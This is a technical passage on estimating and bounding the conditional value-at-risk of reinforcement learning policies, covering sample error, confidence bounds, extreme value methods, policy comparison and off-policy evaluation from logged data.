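Taking the CVaR of single runs across all the possible environments accounts for both ignorance of the environment and chance within it. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates this with an automated taxi. Each morning the taxi doesn't know which roads are busy. It can learn this during the day, but red lights remain a matter of chance. The direct route through the city centre is fastest on average, but heavy traffic and a series of red lights can together make a journey extremely long.

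Rigter and colleagues prove that the CVaR in this setting is again the lowest expected return that a hypothetical opponent can force, but the opponent now splits the budget of 1/α between making bad environments more likely and making bad events within them more likely. This CVaR is useful for choosing a route, but as with the pooled runs of the 100 policies, the number does not show which source of uncertainty made it low. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) keeps the two layers separate. It applies a risk measure such as CVaR across environments, but the score within each environment can be something other than the expected return.

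All these figures depend on the prior and on the list of environments it covers. Wang and Zhou assume that the true environment belongs to the family they model. Bongole and Zamani (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, avoid committing to one prior by studying the least favourable one. They also use a different population, taking the CVaR of a learner's cumulative regret, which is roughly the reward it loses over many episodes because it does not yet know the best policy. A bad case can therefore come from an unfavourable environment, an unlucky course of learning or both.

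### Tasks, users and prompts

A policy can also work well for most of the people it serves and badly for a few. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) describe a product that performs poorly for 10% of clients and puts off new customers despite a high average. They average the return within each task, such as driving on a certain type of road, and then take the CVaR over tasks. The result measures variation between the situations in which a policy is used, which matters to a provider with many different customers. But a road on which the car usually does very well and occasionally crashes may still count as good.

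The choice of population also affects training. Many methods improve a policy by estimating how small changes to it would alter its score. These changes also alter the probability of each run, so some runs enter the worst 5% and others leave it. Methods that reduce noise with a learned estimate of future reward can then misjudge the effect of a change, and may even adjust the policy in the wrong direction. The policy does not affect how often each task comes up, and Greenberg and colleagues prove that, for continuous returns, this source of error disappears when the tail consists of tasks rather than runs.

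When an evaluator wants to measure how well a policy serves people, the result still depends on whether the CVaR is taken over people or over their interactions. Suppose a question-answering service has 100 customers. Five of them ask one question each and get a wrong answer, while the other 95 ask 20 questions each and always get a right one. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the CVaR over customers at α = 0.05 is 0. The CVaR over questions is about 0.95, because the worst 5% of the 1,905 answers is about 95 answers, and only 5 of those are wrong. Evaluators of language models face a similar choice, since they can look for the worst individual answers or average several answers to each prompt and look for the worst prompts. A CVaR over customers also does not track individuals, because the worst-served 5% under a new policy may be different people from the worst-served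 5% under the old one.

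## How accurately can CVaR be estimated by running the policy?

CVaR is easiest to estimate when the evaluator can run a fixed policy many times under the conditions of use. Each run gives one independent return, and the evaluator doesn't have to correct for data collected by another policy. Even then, at α = 1%, an estimate from 1,000 runs averages only the ten worst returns, and the other 990 only help to show where the tail begins.

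### The sample estimate and its error

The usual estimate, the average of the lowest αn of the n recorded returns, is also what the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives when averages over the recorded runs replace the true ones. For large n its variance is approximately

Var((q − X)⁺) / (α²n)

where q is the VaR and (q − X)⁺ is the shortfall below it. A little algebra turns this into

[V + (1 − α)(q − CVaR)²] / (αn)

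where V is the variance of the returns inside the tail. V/(αn) is the error in averaging αn returns. The rest arises because a sample may contain too many or too few runs from the true tail.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 runs of two policies. One has normally distributed returns with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other has a return of 0 on 0.5% of runs and 1 on the rest. Each entry gives the true value and the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

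| Returns | Mean | CVaR at α = 5% | CVaR at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 ± 0.03 | −2.06 ± 0.08 | −2.67 ± 0.15 |
| 0.5% failures | 0.995 ± 0.002 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.22 |

For the normal returns, estimating the 1% CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about 21 times as many runs. For the pass-or-fail returns, the standard error of the 1% CVaR is 100 times that of the mean, because the estimate divides the failure rate, and any error in it, by α = 0.01.

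Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove that the error of the CVaR estimate is approximately normal in large samples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. They assume that the distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing at the VaR, and that the squares of the negative returns have a finite average. The result holds even if the density is zero at the VaR, which makes the VaR itself much harder to estimate. If the density falls to zero like a parabola, halving the VaR's error takes 64 times as many runs, but halving the CVaR's error still takes only four times as many. They also report Chen's 2008 finding that smoothing the estimate brings no worthwhile improvement, so the plain average is a reasonable choice.

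### Why the estimate is optimistic on average

For any cutoff b fixed in advance, the sample version of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α is correct on average, so at b = q its average is the true CVaR. But the estimate uses the b that gives the highest value in the sample, and that value is never below the one at q. The average estimate is therefore at least the true CVaR, and usually higher.

The CVaR of a sample of returns is too high on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. CVaR is a maximum of expressions that are linear in the outcome probabilities, so it is convex in them, and the sample frequencies equal the true probabilities on average.

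If a policy returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. With two runs, the estimate is the lower of the two returns, which has a 1/4 chance of being 1, so the average estimate is 0.25.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that for outcomes within a range of width B, the bias is at most of order B/√(αn). *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies the same bound to the value of policies, with a constant of 1. For returns in [0, 1], 1,000 runs and α = 1%, the bound is 0.32. The actual bias is often far smaller. For the normal returns in the table, it is about 0.02, a fraction of the standard error. When Levy and colleagues trained image classifiers on small random batches, the error from this bias was already negligible with batches of ten.

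An evaluator can measure the effect directly. *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements* (2025) fixes a candidate cutoff and draws several fresh batches of samples. For each batch, it computes the usual estimate, which is too high on average for returns, and the value at the fixed cutoff, which is never too high on average. The true CVaR lies between the long-run averages of these two values, and a standard Student t calculation on the gap in each batch limits how far apart those averages are.

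A CVaR estimate can have little bias and differ little between batches, yet still miss failures that are too rare to appear. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent runs. Suppose such a failure returns −10,000 and every other run returns 0. The true CVaR at α = 1% is −100. About 90% of tests give an estimate of 0, and nearly all the rest give −1,000, because a single failure is then one of the ten lowest returns. The estimate is almost unbiased, but no single test gives a value close to −100. Testers can search deliberately for such failures, as they do with language models, but running the policy under ordinary conditions will usually miss them.

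### Lower bounds when returns have a known range

A safety decision needs a figure that the true CVaR is unlikely to fall below. A 95% lower bound is calculated from the runs by a method whose result exceeds the true CVaR in at most 5% of repeated tests, which corresponds to an error probability δ of 0.05.

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, derived bounds of this kind for outcomes with a known minimum and maximum. In terms of returns between a and m with a continuous distribution, the true CVaR is at least

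estimate − (m − a) √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With returns in [0, 1], δ = 0.05 and α = 1%, the subtracted term is 1.43 after 1,000 runs, so the bound is below the minimum return whatever the runs show.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, start from the whole distribution instead. For every return x, the evaluator knows the share of recorded runs at or below x. The one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) limits the error in all these shares at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no true probability exceeds the recorded share by more than

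ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The evaluator then constructs the worst distribution that this margin allows by removing the best ε-fraction of the recorded returns and placing that probability at the minimum return a. Whenever the inequality holds, the true distribution is at least as good as this one at every quantile, so its CVaR is at least as high. The resulting bound is

CVaR_α(X) ≥ (ε/α) a + (1 − ε/α) × (estimated CVaR at level α − ε)

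if ε is below α, and simply a otherwise. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, put the bound into this form. They found that it gave the same numbers as the original on seven test distributions.

The method needs no continuity assumption and no maximum return, but it does need a minimum return. The 2019 paper swapped the minimum and maximum for the bound that matters here, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected the error. With 10,000 runs, α = 5% and δ = 0.05, the weight ε/α on the minimum is about 0.24. A minimum of −1,000 would therefore contribute about −245 to the bound, even if no recorded run came near it.

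### Two calculations at 95% confidence

Suppose returns lie in [0, 1] and α = 1%. The DKW bound stays at 0 until ε = √(ln 20/(2n)) falls below 0.01, which takes n = 14,979 runs even if every run returns 1.

Now suppose that 1,000 runs all return 1, and let p be the probability of a return below 1. The chance of seeing no such return in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.00299. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.3%. In the worst case all those runs return 0, which makes the CVaR

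1 − 0.00299/0.01 ≈ 0.70

This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *STaR-Bets* (2025) describes as obtained by inverting the binomial distribution function. The argument also works when the returns differ. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of future runs will return less than the lowest of the 1,000 recorded returns. For returns in [0, 1], the CVaR at α = 1% is then at least 0.70 times the lowest recorded return.

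The DKW inequality does so much worse than the binomial calculation because it uses the same margin across the whole distribution. After 1,000 runs that margin is 3.9 percentage points, which suits the middle, where the recorded shares vary most. The shares vary much less near the ends, so the binomial calculation gives a smaller margin there.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, also obtain a smaller margin when the estimated loss in the tail is low. When that loss is near zero, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/(αn) instead of 1/√(αn). They use the dual form of CVaR to replace each loss with a transformed loss whose mean equals the CVaR, so standard methods for estimating a mean apply.

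The table shows the 95% lower bound at α = 1% when every run returns 1. Brown's formula requires a continuous distribution, so its column applies to returns that vary very slightly just below 1.

| Runs | Brown | Thomas and Learned-Miller (DKW) | Mhammedi and colleagues | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
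| 15,000 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.997 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their DKW bound was significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments. Brown's is tighter here because, as Thomas notes, the DKW margin grows in proportion to 1/α, and Brown's only in proportion to 1/√α. The better bound therefore depends on the tail level α. With perfect results, the DKW bound is higher only when α is above about 7%.

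The binomial figure is modest but useful. It is compatible with the 1-in-10,000 failure, because if a failed run returns 0, the true CVaR is 0.99, well above 0.70. Knowing the minimum return makes the figure possible, because it limits how much an unseen failure can lower the CVaR.

### Returns without a known minimum

If losses have no limit, no number of good runs can give a lower bound on CVaR without a further assumption, because an event too rare to appear in the test could cause a loss large enough to bring CVaR below any given figure. VaR doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) therefore bounds the error of VaR without restricting the tail, but for CVaR it assumes that outcomes quickly become rarer as they get more extreme.

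They use two versions of that assumption. A sub-Gaussian variable with parameter σ satisfies

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ

where μ is the mean. This makes large deviations at most about as likely as under a normal distribution. A sub-exponential variable has to meet the condition only for λ close to zero, which permits heavier tails, such as that of the exponential distribution.

These results are hard to use for approving a policy. The constants depend on the density near the VaR, which the evaluator doesn't know. The bound also limits only the chance that the sample overstates the tail loss, whereas a safety decision has to guard against understating it. Mhammedi and colleagues bound the understatement, with explicit constants, for both kinds of variable. But the evaluator still has to supply σ, and 1,000 ordinary runs provide little evidence of how severe the most extreme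 ones can be.

For still heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes only a limit on some moment of the outcome, meaning the average of its size raised to some power. It then truncates extreme values before estimating CVaR, so that a single enormous observation can't dominate the result. But the truncated observations are the losses that a safety evaluator most wants to know about, and the guarantee depends on the assumed limit being correct.

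The better solution is often to derive a minimum return from the task itself. A trading program with a fixed budget and no ability to borrow can't lose more than that budget. If the worst possible outcome is that a robot is destroyed without damaging anything else, the cost of replacing it sets the minimum.

### Borrowing information from another distribution

When real runs are expensive, the evaluator may prefer to use a simulator. Pariente and Indelman bound the CVaR of a variable X using an auxiliary variable Y that is easier to sample. If X's probability of falling at or below any given return exceeds Y's by at most ε, the formula from the DKW method applies, with Y replacing the recorded runs and *a* equal to the lowest return possible under either variable. If the evaluator knows Y only from n samples, the DKW margin is added to ε. The bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller is the special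 case in which Y follows the distribution of the recorded runs.

In one experiment, X was a mixture of five normal distributions cut off at −1 and 1, and Y was a single normal distribution with matching mean and variance, cut off at the same points. Sampling Y was about 3.6 times as fast as sampling X, and computing both bounds from Y was about 3.2 times as fast as estimating the CVaR of X directly. The tail level α was 20%, which favors the method. At α = 1%, a simulator whose probabilities may be off by one percentage point gives no information beyond the minimum return.

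The evaluator also needs a value for ε, which in the experiment came from simulating both distributions. If X is the behaviour of a real robot, estimating ε with the DKW inequality takes as many real runs as before, so the approach helps only when engineers know the simulator's error from some other source. The paper also covers margins that vary with the return, which tighten the bound when the simulator is known to be especially accurate in the tail.

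The method is better suited to planning on a computer, where both the detailed model and the simplified one are available. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies it to problems where the policy has only partial information about its situation. The planner evaluates actions under a simplified model and discards any whose bounds show that it is worse than an alternative. In the paper's tests, the bounds reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones and saved substantial computing time. The guarantee is relative to the detailed model, so it does not cover errors in that model.

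### The bootstrap and extreme value theory

Many evaluators use the bootstrap to put an interval on an estimate. They draw n of the recorded returns at random with replacement, compute the CVaR of that sample, and repeat this several thousand times. They then take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method requires no variance formula and works well when many recorded runs lie in the tail.

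Bootstrap confidence intervals for CVaR can fail badly when the tail is small, because resampling can't produce a return worse than the worst one recorded. If 1,000 runs all return 1, every resample does too, and the interval contains only 1. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens in about 90% of such tests, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true CVaR at most 10% of the time. Even if the runs include one failure, about 37% of resamples omit it. The normal approximation also gives a zero-width interval when all 1,000 returns are identical, because their estimated variance is zero.

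Extreme value theory tries to go beyond the recorded returns by fitting a curve to the tail. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a return falls below a sufficiently low threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. (This σ is unrelated to the sub-Gaussian parameter.) A negative ξ means that losses have a limit, zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavier one. If a fraction t of the runs falls below u and ξ is below 1 but not zero, the fitted values at a smaller tail level α are

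VaR = u − (σ/ξ) ((t/α)^ξ − 1)

CVaR = VaR − (σ + ξ(u − VaR)) / (1 − ξ)

If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss in the tail is infinite.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fall below u = −10 and that a generalized Pareto fit to those runs gives a scale of σ = 2 and a shape of ξ = 0.3. The extrapolated CVaR at α = 0.1%, a tail that contains only one of the runs, is about −34. The standard error of ξ from 50 runs is about 0.18, so the data are also compatible with ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.6. With σ held at 2, those values give CVaRs of about −20 and −94.

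The choice of threshold adds another error. A high threshold includes runs to which the theory doesn't yet apply, and a low one leaves too few runs to fit. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016) shows that its extreme-value estimates carry a bias even in large samples, and corrects it with a further quantity that also has to be estimated. (Its "conditional value-at-risk" is a VaR given current conditions, and its "expected shortfall" is what others call CVaR.)

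The most doubtful assumption for learned policies is that the worst losses follow the same pattern as the moderately bad ones. This is plausible for delivery delays, where the same traffic causes both short and long delays. It is much less plausible for a robot that is usually a few seconds late but occasionally drives down a staircase, because its delays provide no information about those accidents.

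### Comparing the CVaRs of two policies

The difference between two policies' estimated CVaRs includes the errors of both estimates. If each policy has 1,000 independent runs and normal returns with standard deviation 1, the standard error of the difference between their 1% CVaRs is √2 × 0.145, or about 0.21. A test at the 5% level rejects equality only if the observed difference is at least about 0.4.

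With pass-or-fail returns, a few runs can produce a large difference in estimated CVaR. Suppose the new policy fails twice in 1,000 runs and the baseline fails six times. The estimated CVaR at α = 1% is then 0.8 for the new policy and 0.4 for the baseline. Even if the two policies were equally reliable, the new one would have two or fewer of the eight failures about 14% of the time.

A more cautious method is to compute a 97.5% lower bound for the new policy and a 97.5% upper bound for the baseline. The two bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. If the new policy succeeds on all 1,000 runs and the baseline fails on ten, the exact binomial bounds are at least 0.63 for the new policy's CVaR and at most 0.52 for the baseline's, so the evidence supports an improvement.

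Running both policies from the same starting situations can reduce the noise in the estimated CVaR difference. For each run, the evaluator computes q − (q − X)⁺/α, where q is that policy's own estimated VaR. The evaluator then takes the difference between the two policies in each situation and estimates the standard error from the spread of those differences. Pairing helps when the same situations are hard for both policies, but it reduces the noise very little if they fail in unrelated situations.

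A common alternative, the permutation test, shuffles the labels "new" and "baseline" among the runs. It is exact when the two return distributions are identical. But two policies can have the same CVaR and different distributions, and the test may then reject the hypothesis of equal CVaR too often.

Choosing among many candidates makes the estimate even more optimistic, because the policy with the highest estimated CVaR has probably also been lucky. If a developer tests 20 policies and then picks one, dividing δ by 20 makes all 20 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. For a policy with 1,000 perfect runs, this lowers the bound from 0.70 to 0.40. Mhammedi and colleagues instead give a bound that covers policies chosen during training on the same data, with a penalty for how far the choice moves from a distribution over policies that the developer fixed beforehand.

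### Checking a stated CVaR against later outcomes

Suppose two teams state different CVaRs for the same policy, and the operator wants to use later runs to decide which team was closer. If the teams had stated means, the operator could square the difference between each outcome and each stated mean, and over many runs the correct mean would get the lowest average. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule of this kind always gives its true value the lowest expected score. VaR is elicitable, but Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR is not, as Zwingmann and Holzmann report.

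A small example proves this. Let α = 0.5. On dry days a policy always returns 1. On wet days it returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 2 with probability 0.75. The CVaR is 1 on both kinds of day. If half the days are wet, the overall probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, and the CVaR is (0.375 × 1)/0.5 = 0.75. Suppose a suitable scoring rule existed. A stated value of 1 would have the lowest expected score on both dry and wet days, and therefore over all days, even though the CVaR over all days is 0.75.

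This does not prevent anyone from estimating CVaR, and a statement of VaR and CVaR together can be scored. Fissler and Ziegel found the scoring rules for the pair in 2016, and Zwingmann and Holzmann use them to derive their results on the sample estimate. Let v be the stated VaR, c the stated CVaR and y the return of a later run. One rule from the family is

score = (v − y)⁺ − α(v − y) + e^c (c − z − 1), where z = v − (v − y)⁺/α

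and lower is better. The first two terms score the VaR alone. The quantity z is the expression from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for a single run, with v as the cutoff. If v is the true VaR, z averages to the true CVaR, and the last term is then lowest on average when c equals that CVaR.

The earlier policy fails outright on 4% of runs, half succeeds on 8% and otherwise succeeds. At α = 0.10, its VaR is 0.5 and its CVaR is 0.3. Reporting both values correctly gives an expected score of −1.288, where lower is better. Reporting the right VaR but a CVaR of 0.45 gives −1.271. This gap is small compared with the variation between runs, so it takes about 440 runs for the expected gap to reach 1.645 standard errors, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at 5%.

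The average of z also gives a direct check on a single claim. Its expected value can't exceed the true CVaR, whatever v is, so an average well above c shows that c is too low. If the average is well below c, it shows only that at least one of c and v is wrong. An operator who plans to check a claimed CVaR after deployment should therefore ask for the VaR as well.

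## Can CVaR be estimated from data that another policy collected?

Before a deployment, the evaluator usually has logs from the baseline but no runs of the new policy. Running the new policy to see its worst 5% would risk the harm that the evaluator wants to rule out. Off-policy evaluation means judging one policy from another's logs. An evaluator can either reweight the logged runs to represent runs of the new policy, or fit the new policy's return distribution from individual logged steps. Both methods can estimate CVaR, but neither can provide information about actions that the baseline never took.

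### Importance weighting

Let π(a|o) be the probability that the new policy takes action a after observing o, and β(a|o) the same probability for the baseline. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for rewards and next situations. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

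ρ = π(a₀|o₀)/β(a₀|o₀) × … × π(a_T|o_T)/β(a_T|o_T)

This ratio is the run's importance weight. A run with weight 4 is four times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline. The evaluator can calculate the weight without knowing how the environment works.

Now take any quantity f that depends on the run h. Averaging ρf over the baseline's runs gives the right answer for the new policy, because

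Σ P_β(h) × [P_π(h)/P_β(h)] × f(h) = Σ P_π(h) f(h)

If f is the return G, this recovers the mean return of the new policy. The weighted returns ρG have the same mean as the new policy's returns but a different distribution, so taking their CVaR doesn't give the new policy's CVaR. For example, a poor run with a large weight can become a large number.

The remedy is to apply the weight ρ to a different quantity, f, which is 1 if the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. The average of ρf is then the probability that the new policy's return is at most v. Repeating this for every v gives the whole distribution of returns, from which CVaR can be calculated.

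In a small example, a delivery policy chooses between a slow route and a short one. The baseline takes the slow route with probability 0.8 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.2, so each run on the slow route gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each run on the short route gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The table shows 100 logged runs of the baseline.

| Run | Logged runs | Return | Weight | Estimated share under the new policy | Weighted return |
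|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 80 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Short route, no delay | 19 | 10 | 4 | 0.76 | 40 |
| Short route, long delay | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |

The new policy's estimated mean is 9.24, compared with 8.31 for the baseline. At α = 0.10, its worst tenth consists of the 0.04 with a long delay and 0.06 from the slow route, so the estimated CVaR is

(0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 8) / 0.10 = 5.2

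The baseline's CVaR is 7.3. The weighted returns in the last column also have a mean of 9.24, but their CVaR is 2. Their lowest tenth contains only slow runs, which were ordinary deliveries, and the delayed run isn't in it.

The estimate of 5.2 depends heavily on one logged delay. With no delays among the 20 short runs it would be 8, and with two it would be 2.4. If the short route causes a long delay 5% of the time, about 36% of logs with 20 short runs will contain no long delays.

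### Universal Off-Policy Evaluation

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn the weighted indicator into a full method with confidence bounds. For n logged runs with returns G_i and weights ρ_i, they estimate the distribution as

F̂(v) = (1/n) Σ ρ_i 1{G_i ≤ v}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. They prove that this estimate is correct on average for every v and approaches the true distribution as the log grows, even if several baselines produced the log. In a finite log the weights rarely add up to exactly n, so the estimated probabilities may total more or less than 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n corrects the total and usually reduces the noise, but it introduces a bias. With a single logged run, for instance, the estimate would simply describe the baseline.

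For CVaR, let q̂ be the smallest logged return at which F̂ reaches α. The estimate is

q̂ − (1/(αn)) Σ ρ_i (q̂ − G_i)⁺

In the delivery example, this gives 8 − (0.04 × 7)/0.10 = 5.2, as before. This version is in the paper's appendix, while the main text has a simpler formula that adds up all the weighted returns at or below q̂ and divides by α. The simpler formula is suitable only for continuous distributions. For the deliveries it gives 16.4, which is more than any delivery earned.

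The next step is a confidence band around the whole distribution. The DKW inequality gives such a band for a policy's own runs, but it does not apply directly here because weighted runs count unequally. Chandak and colleagues therefore choose a few returns as key points. At each key point κ, the mean of ρ1{G ≤ κ} is the true cumulative probability, so they can use a confidence interval for a mean. They divide the permitted error probability δ among the key points. They can also bound the distribution between key points because a cumulative probability never falls as the return rises, so an upper limit at one return also holds at every lower return.

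The upper edge of the band puts as much probability on low returns as the data allow, so its CVaR is the lower bound on the new policy's CVaR. Suppose that returns can't be below 0, and that the upper limits are 0.06 at a return of 2 and 0.15 at a return of 7. The worst distribution in the band then has probability 0.06 at 0 and 0.09 at 2. At α = 0.10 the bound is (0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 2)/0.10 = 0.8. The same band gives bounds on the mean, the variance and every quantile, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

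Large weights make the band wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities with a known range, gives a margin of w√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) at a single key point, where w is the largest possible weight. At δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.10 requires about 150 runs if w is 1, but about 2,400 if w is 4. Chandak and colleagues use a sharper interval designed for importance weights, and set aside 5% of the log to choose the key points. An evaluator who cares only about CVaR can choose key points that tighten the low end of the band.

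The method was tested on a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a simulated recommender system and a navigation task with partial observations. Each test had 30 trials with δ = 0.05, and the distribution estimates used about 95,000 samples. The estimates were accurate for CVaR as well as for the mean, variance and median. The guaranteed bounds on CVaR needed more data to tighten than those on the median. Bootstrap intervals were much narrower but had no guarantee, and they can miss rare failures, as they can with a policy's own runs.

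These tests favoured the method because each baseline mixed the new policy with random choice, and the new policy made up at least half of the mixture. The baseline therefore took every action at least half as often as the new policy would, so no single step could multiply an importance weight by more than 2. A baseline already in use may differ much more from its replacement.

The guarantee also requires the log to include the probability with which the baseline chose each action. With those probabilities, the weights are correct even if the baseline acted on information missing from the log. If doctors made the logged decisions, nobody knows the probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them and the guarantee no longer holds. If the doctors also relied on something they didn't write down, the estimate may be wrong even with unlimited data.

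The lower bound on CVaR needs a known minimum return and future conditions that resemble past ones. If the new policy's cumulative probabilities may differ by up to ε at a new site, the evaluator can widen the band by ε on each side. In a recommender simulation where users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes, bounds that ignored the drift did not contain the future distribution.

### Weights over long runs

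An importance weight is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between the policies compound. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight then grows by 4% per step. As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs are about as informative as n divided by the average squared weight runs of the new policy. So 10,000 logged runs are about as informative as 6,800 runs of the new policy if each run has 10 steps, 200 if each has 100 steps, and four if each has 200.

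A new policy that always takes the same one of the two actions is even harder to evaluate. Only about one in a million logged 20-step runs takes that action at every step, and the rest have a weight of zero.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the run, and say this may be unavoidable when what happens next can depend on the whole history. Combining the weights with a learned model of the environment reduces the variance, but the error can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

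### Fitting the return distribution

When the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, the evaluator can avoid weighting whole runs. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, work backwards from the last step, much as one would if all the probabilities were known. Their method, Fitted Likelihood Estimation, starts by fitting the distribution of the final reward for each situation and action. For each earlier step it then does the following with every logged transition:

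1. It draws the action that the new policy would take in the next situation.
2. It draws a future return for that situation and action from the distribution fitted in the previous round.
3. It adds the logged reward.

The method then fits a generative model to the distribution of these sums by maximum likelihood. Once it has done this for the earliest step, it averages over starting situations and the new policy's first actions to get the distribution of the whole return. It doesn't learn how one situation leads to another, as a full model of the environment would. It also doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities or complete runs.

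The method instead needs two conditions. The coverage constant C limits how much larger the average squared fitting error can be where the new policy goes than in the logged data. If the new policy reaches each combination of situation and action at most ten times as often as it appears in the data, C is at most 10. The other condition, Bellman completeness, requires that the chosen family of models can represent the exact result of every backward step. An evaluator who uses a neural network can rarely verify this condition.

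Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, a run has H steps, the log has n transitions, and the method chooses among M candidate models at each step. The results of Wu and colleagues then imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in CVaR is at most

(4 H^2.5 √C / α) × √(ln(HM/δ)/n)

As with a policy's own runs, CVaR divides any error in the tail probabilities by α, so halving α quadruples the data needed for the same bound. With H = 10, C = 4, M = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 would take about 31 billion transitions. The formula shows how the data requirement grows, but it is far too loose to use for approving a policy.

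In practice, the fit can be much better than the formula suggests. Wu and colleagues tested a 20-step task in which any wrong action leads to a bad final reward. They measured the total variation distance between the fitted and true distributions, which is the share of probability in the wrong place. At the first step, it was 0.039 for a mixture of normal distributions, 0.071 for a fixed grid of returns, 0.292 for a diffusion model and 0.603 for an older method based on quantiles. The mixture had an advantage because the true distribution was also a mixture of normals. The researchers had also sampled good and bad situations evenly at every step. A misplaced 3.9% could still make up 78% of the tail at α = 0.05, so the CVaR can be inaccurate even when the overall fit is good.

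### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), improves the fitting step by examining which measure of mismatch the evaluator should minimise at each backward step. Some natural choices, including total variation distance, fail because repeated backward steps may not shrink errors measured that way. The squared Cramér distance, which compares cumulative distributions, does work, and its error bound shrinks faster with more data than the one for Fitted Likelihood Estimation. Some of the paper's other variants allow returns with no known limits.

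On seven Atari games, their methods were more accurate than earlier ones in most cases. The two policies in the main tests were similar, since both followed the same trained player but one acted at random 30% of the time and the other 40%. The theory still requires coverage and completeness, and Hong and colleagues concede that completeness may be too restrictive in practice.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a neural network to estimate the return at any quantile level, instead of only at fixed levels. This suits CVaR, which is an average of quantiles. They report that learning the whole distribution takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone.

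That claim doesn't imply that CVaR in a small tail is as easy to estimate as the mean. Both papers measure error by Wasserstein distances, the simplest of which is the average gap between the true and fitted quantiles. If all of that gap lies in the worst α-fraction, the error in CVaR can reach the distance divided by α, or 20 times the distance at α = 0.05. Kuang and colleagues also train their network on quantile levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about 5% of the draws fall in that tail.

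### Actions the baseline never took

Importance weighting requires overlap: the baseline must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take in the same situation. Otherwise, the log has no evidence of what the missing actions lead to. This leaves CVaR much more uncertain than the mean. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and on 2% of its runs the new policy takes an action that the baseline never took. If all its other runs return 1, the mean must be between 0.98 and 1, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If the new policy takes that action on 5% of runs, the CVaR can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

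The weighted estimate doesn't reveal this and gives a CVaR of about 1, because no logged run contains the untried action and its 2% is missing from the estimated distribution. The calculation counts upwards from the lowest returns, so it in effect places the missing probability among the best outcomes. A more cautious evaluator can estimate the probability of returns above each v and treat the remaining probability as runs with the minimum return, which gives a CVaR of 0.6 in the example.

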